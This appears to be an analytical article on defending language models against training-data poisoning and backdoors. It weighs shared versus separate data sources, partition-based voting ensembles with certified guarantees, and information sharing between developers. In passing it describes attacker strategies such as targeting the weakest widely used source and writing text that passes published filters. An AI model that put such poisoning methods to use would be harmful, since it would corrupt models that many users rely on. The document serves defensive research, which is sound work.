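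Relying on several models helps against harms such as planted opinions and subtle coding errors, which a user can notice by asking a second model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government buy models from several developers so that its employees can use each model to check the others' work. But if one backdoored coding agent would be enough to let an attacker into a power grid, ten sources would give the attacker ten chances. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the risk from each source would have to be about 0.5%.

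Developers who share a source can also share the cost of inspecting it. If joint inspection cut the risk from 5% to 1%, the average number of failures would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. By Banerjee and Aarne's reasoning, an attacker must plant 25,000 poisoned documents to get 250 past a filter that catches 99% of them, and 250,000 if the filter catches 99.9%. But when developers share a filter, any poisoned text it misses can reach all of them. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can write text that passes it, but the makers of open corpora publish theirs.

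A shared source can also be repaired faster. Suppose maintainers remove poison from a popular source in 10 days, while poison in an obscure one lasts 100. The average harm is 5 developer-days for the shared source (0.5 × 10) and 50 for the separate ones (0.5 × 100). This argument works best for rankings and live search, because cleaning a source doesn't remove what models have already learned from it in training.

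### An attacker who picks the target

These calculations assume that poisoning happens by chance, but an attacker chooses which source to poison. Suppose nine of the ten sources have a 2% risk and the tenth has a 32% risk. The average is still 5%, but an attacker who needs only one victim will target the tenth source and succeed 32% of the time. Relying on a variety of sources helps this attacker unless every source is well defended.

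Poisoning a shared source can compromise ten models at once, so an attacker has reason to put far more effort into it than into a source only one model uses. That effort may raise the risk above 5%. If the risk rose to 20%, two models would fail on average instead of half a model.

The figure of one in ten trillion is also unrealistic, because an attacker can use the same method on every source. If there is a 1% chance that somebody has a method that works on all ten sources and uses it, the chance that all ten models fail is about 1%, which is 100 billion times that figure.

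### Mixing sources in one model

So far each developer has used only one source, but real developers mix many. Mixing may be the worst arrangement for backdoors, because clean text from the other sources does little to weaken them. If poison in one source is enough to plant a backdoor, a model trained on all ten sources is exposed to poison in any of them. Ten developers using the same mixture would have a 40% chance of failing together, and four models would fail on average.

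Mixing sources dilutes poison that lowers general quality. In Halder and colleagues' power law, the damage is proportional to the poisoned share of the data raised to a power, *a*. A model that draws on ten sources instead of one is about ten times as likely to take in some poison, but the dose is a tenth as large. The average damage therefore falls if *a* is greater than 1 and rises if *a* is smaller, and their theory allows both.

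A developer could instead cap the amount of text it takes from each source. This helps against backdoors only if the developer discards text, and that can mean discarding most of it. Common Crawl supplies 97% of Olmo 3's pretraining documents, and cutting that share to 50% without finding new material would require discarding 94 of every 100 documents.

### Variety that isn't real

A developer can draw on several datasets and still depend on one source, usually Common Crawl. The dataset in *GneissWeb* (2025) is a filtered version of FineWeb. The paper also describes a dataset that combines FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, Zyda-1 and Dolma-CC, at least three of which come from Common Crawl. Datasets can share processing as well. *Olmo 3* (2025) reused plain text already extracted for DCLM where possible, so anything that survived extraction for DCLM was also available to Olmo 3.

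Corpora filtered by different teams can still overlap heavily. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* combined seven Arabic corpora containing 301 billion tokens and found that 41% of them were near-duplicates. About 29 billion of the remaining tokens had appeared in exactly two corpora, and 1.3 billion in five.

The researchers applied this by treating each corpus as an independent vote on a document's quality. A model trained only on documents that at least two corpora had kept scored 0.161 on their tests, compared with 0.154 for the best single corpus. Agreement between corpora is therefore a useful sign of ordinary quality. As a defence against poison, it could backfire, because a planted page that got into Common Crawl and past two filters would count as better than a genuine page that only one team had kept.

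Datasets that overlap little aren't necessarily independent either. One of the seven, ArabicWeb24, kept 94% of its documents after the researchers removed duplicates, yet it also came from Common Crawl. Its makers had kept pages that others threw away. A developer needs to compare datasets' sources as well as their contents.

Text that differs from the general datasets does exist, but it tends to be specialised. *RefinedGAW* (2026) found that about nine in ten documents in a corpus of German academic websites had no near-match in the general German datasets it checked, although its method can miss some matches.

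Models are another hidden source, since developers use them to write, select and judge training data. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used AI agents to trace these connections through public documents. They found that four model releases had 1,060 dependencies on other models and datasets, in chains of up to eight steps. Some of the training examples for DR Tulu, a research model, trace back to Claude Sonnet 3.7 through another project. Developers hadn't known about some of these dependencies. The count includes only publicly documented dependencies, so a secretive company will look more independent than it is.

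*Model Maps* (2026) found that many of the datasets it traced go back to material from OpenAI. It also reports that Anthropic noticed Claude 4 repeating falsehoods that Claude 3 had made up, because the company had unintentionally collected Claude 3's answers from the web. A developer that runs its own crawler can therefore still end up training on output from its own or a rival's models.

How much this matters for poisoning depends partly on how the models are related. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which one model picked up a trait from another's output even though the text was unrelated to it. This happened only when both models came from the same base model. Ordinary poison, such as a false claim in the text itself, can affect a model whether or not it shares a base model with the one that produced the text.

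### Separate data for separate jobs

A single developer can use several data sources so that an attacker has to poison more than one. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggested taking the data for the reward model from one source and the data for the first fine-tuning from another. If each source independently had a 5% chance of being poisoned, the chance that both were poisoned would be only 0.25%, but the chance that at least one was would be 9.75%.

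The researchers found that a clean reward model seldom picked promotional answers until these were common, but this is only indirect evidence that the defence works. They had the reward model rank answers from fully poisoned language models, and didn't train the language models further on its choices. Every attack succeeded if more than 5.3% of the language model's answers mentioned the subject in the intended way after the first fine-tuning. Poisoning the reward data alone would therefore work mainly for names that a clean model already mentions often. The largest model had 11 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have tested the defence from start to finish.

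The developer would have to pay a second supplier or make do with less data at each stage. The two sources must also actually be separate. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Olmo 3's training used one model, Qwen3 32B, both to write answers for the preference data and to judge answers during reinforcement learning. A flaw in Qwen could have affected both stages.

Private evaluations would keep one corrupted public test from leading every developer to the same bad choice. They wouldn't stop BenchDoor data that raises scores on clean tests, though. Each company would also have to write its own questions, and nobody could compare its scores with a rival's. A developer could reasonably publish results on shared benchmarks and use private ones to decide what to release.

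Arena platforms could publish several rankings instead of one. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* analysed about 89,000 votes and counted a vote as covered if at least one ranking predicted it closely enough. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while a single overall ranking covered 21%. Part of that gain is automatic, because even a ranking and its reverse would together cover most votes without being informative. But voters differed systematically by language, so a developer serving Hungarian users would learn more from Hungarian votes. However, a ranking based on fewer votes is easier to rig, and the study didn't simulate an attack.

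### Models that vote

Spreading reliance over several models within one system can provably limit the effect of poisoned data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divided a dataset into k groups, trained a separate model on each and had the models vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group based only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example changes only one group, one model and at most one vote.

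Suppose 50 models classify a photograph. Of these, 35 vote for "cat", ten for "dog" and five for other animals. An attacker who controls 12 models can turn 12 cat votes into dog votes, but "cat" still wins by 23 to 22. In general, the answer is safe against r added or removed examples if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2r + 1

The number r is called a certificate, and it can't be more than half the number of models. The guarantee holds however clever the poison is, and even if the dataset was already poisoned. If the votes show a wide enough margin, removing up to r poisoned examples wouldn't have changed the answer. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors planted through the training data, provided that the trigger has no effect on clean models.

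More models allow a larger certificate, but each model trains on less data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The last column gives the number of added or removed images that the vote provably withstands for at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certificate |
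|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

Models can learn digits from 20 examples, but not photographs. The 250 models trained on CIFAR-10 were so inaccurate that they disagreed with one another, which shrank the certificate.

The method did far better when the researchers assumed that an attacker could change only the labels. Every model could then train on all the photographs without labels, and use labels only from its own group. With 1,000 models, the vote was 89% accurate and withstood 392 changed labels. A developer that trusts its pretraining text but not its annotators is in a somewhat similar position.

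In general, there may be no defence much better than voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no method can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. With the most efficient possible learner, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit. For a task that takes 1,000 clean examples to learn, a defence could withstand on the order of 1,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of a million.

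### Voting with language models

Language models are harder to protect this way because each word depends on the words before it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) had the models vote on one token at a time, with every model continuing from the winning token. They also calculated how many poisoned examples it would take to produce a particular harmful answer, which is usually more than it takes to change the wording.

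The largest test used 50,000 examples of software tool use, split into 500 groups of 100, with a copy of a one-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on each group. For the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a wrong tool. The models' vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all 500 models at once would restore the speed but require 500 times the hardware.

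The guarantees were much weaker for preference data, which was split into only 20 groups. Against nine poisoned examples, the basic method guaranteed the first token of the answer for 10–46% of prompts, depending on the model. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised that range to 42–62%.

Actual attacks were much less successful than the certificates allow for. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to promote companies and political subjects, the most successful attack worked 49% of the time against a single model and 6% of the time against the vote. Certificates are calculated as if one bad example were enough to take over a model, which is rarely true.

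For a frontier model, the main obstacle is lost quality. A guarantee against 250 planted documents takes at least 501 models, all in agreement. FineWeb contains about 15 trillion tokens, so splitting it among 501 models would give each about 30 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and hundreds of models that small are unlikely to match one large one. Training 501 large models on separate text would require 501 times as much text as training one.

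A developer willing to give up the proof could use far fewer models. If someone planted 250 documents in a corpus divided among ten models, each model would train on about 25 of them, which is probably too few to plant a backdoor in any model. Planting one in most of the ten would require around 2,500 documents, or 1,500 if the attacker could work out which model would train on which document. Each model would still train on only a tenth of the text, and nobody has tested this on pretraining data.

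The developer could also give each model a different source, so that someone who controlled one source would control only one vote. If ten such models agreed, four corrupt sources couldn't have changed the result. This guarantee holds only if the votes are independent. A page that appears in six of the sources, for example, can influence six votes. Ghitu and Wicker's 500 models all started from the same base model, and a backdoor in that model could have controlled every vote.

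### Accurate models with fewer shared errors

Developers might not need separate sources if they could train models on the same data but have them make different mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning*, co-written by Jon Kleinberg, examines how far this is possible. The goal is several models that are each accurate and seldom all wrong about the same case.

If a model has probability q of being wrong about a certain person, t models trained on independent samples are all wrong about that person with probability q^t. If q is 10% and there are three samples, that probability is one in 1,000.

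When the models share one sample, the result depends on why they go wrong. The paper proves that some errors can't be avoided without more data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group. A sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from the group, and then every model trained on it may reject such applicants. Getting that chance below 1% takes about 4,600 people, however many models learn from them. In the worst case, the amount of data must grow in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable chance that all the models fail.

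Other errors come from random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. Running the training again with new random choices can then help. The proof requires a stable method, meaning one that usually gives the same answer about a person when the sample changes but the random choices don't. If r is the probability that the answer changes and q is below one half, k models trained on the same sample satisfy

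chance that all k are wrong ≤ (2q + √r)^k

With q at 5% and r at 1%, the limit for three models is 0.8%. The limit holds for at least 90% of possible samples and isn't guaranteed for the rest. Making a method this stable takes so much extra data that the researchers usually recommend splitting the data instead.

Even when the total amount of data is fixed, two models that each learn from half of it may both be wrong less often than a single model trained on all of it is wrong. The rate at which both are wrong shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of examples and d measures the complexity of the rules that the models can learn. The single model's worst-case error shrinks only in proportion to (d/n) × log(n/d). If n is 1,000 times d, the difference is a factor of about seven, ignoring constants.

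The proofs cover yes-or-no questions and honest random samples, and the result for splitting also assumes that some available rule is always right. None of the proofs includes an attacker. But poison in a shared dataset resembles the missing group because the fault is in the data, so new random choices won't remove it. The researchers warn that running many models "provides false security" without independent data. An attacker who can reach both halves of a dataset could also defeat splitting.

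### Cooperation between competitors

Developers who use different sources can still help one another detect poison, most simply by comparing hashes of their copies of a dataset. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that each developer keep copies in several places and check them regularly, and the same check would work between companies. A mismatch would show that somebody's copy had changed. Poison that was in the dataset from the start would go unnoticed because all the copies would match. Companies may also be reluctant to share hashes, since a rival that holds the same document can use its hash to find out who trained on it.

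Reporting suspected poisoning would be more useful, but the company that reports it bears most of the cost. Suppose a warning would save each of nine rivals $1 million and cost the company that gives it $3 million in lost customers and legal fees. The industry would be $6 million better off, but the company would do better to keep quiet. It may even prefer not to look for poisoning because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, a developer that can't train the poison out of a model may have to start the training run again, which they call financially catastrophic.

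Some arrangements for sharing warnings exist or are planned. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an information-sharing agreement among AI developers. Banerjee and Aarne consider it a sign that companies see the need, but note that it lacks government participation and the legal protection that would let companies exchange commercially sensitive information. American law shields companies from antitrust action when they share some kinds of security information, but Banerjee and Aarne warn that this shield may not cover data poisoning.

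The American government's 2025 AI Action Plan proposes an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security. Banks and defence contractors already have similar programmes. The centre would serve critical infrastructure operators that use AI. Banerjee and Aarne want it to also include the companies that build the models, data centre operators and intelligence agencies, and to cover poisoning explicitly.

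Their proposed members are all American, but developers all over the world train on Common Crawl and on one another's datasets. Maps of dependencies like the one by Adhikesaven and colleagues could help a warning reach developers elsewhere, because whoever found poison in a dataset could look up which models had used it. A public warning would also alert the attacker, so a developer might want to warn the dataset's maintainers first.
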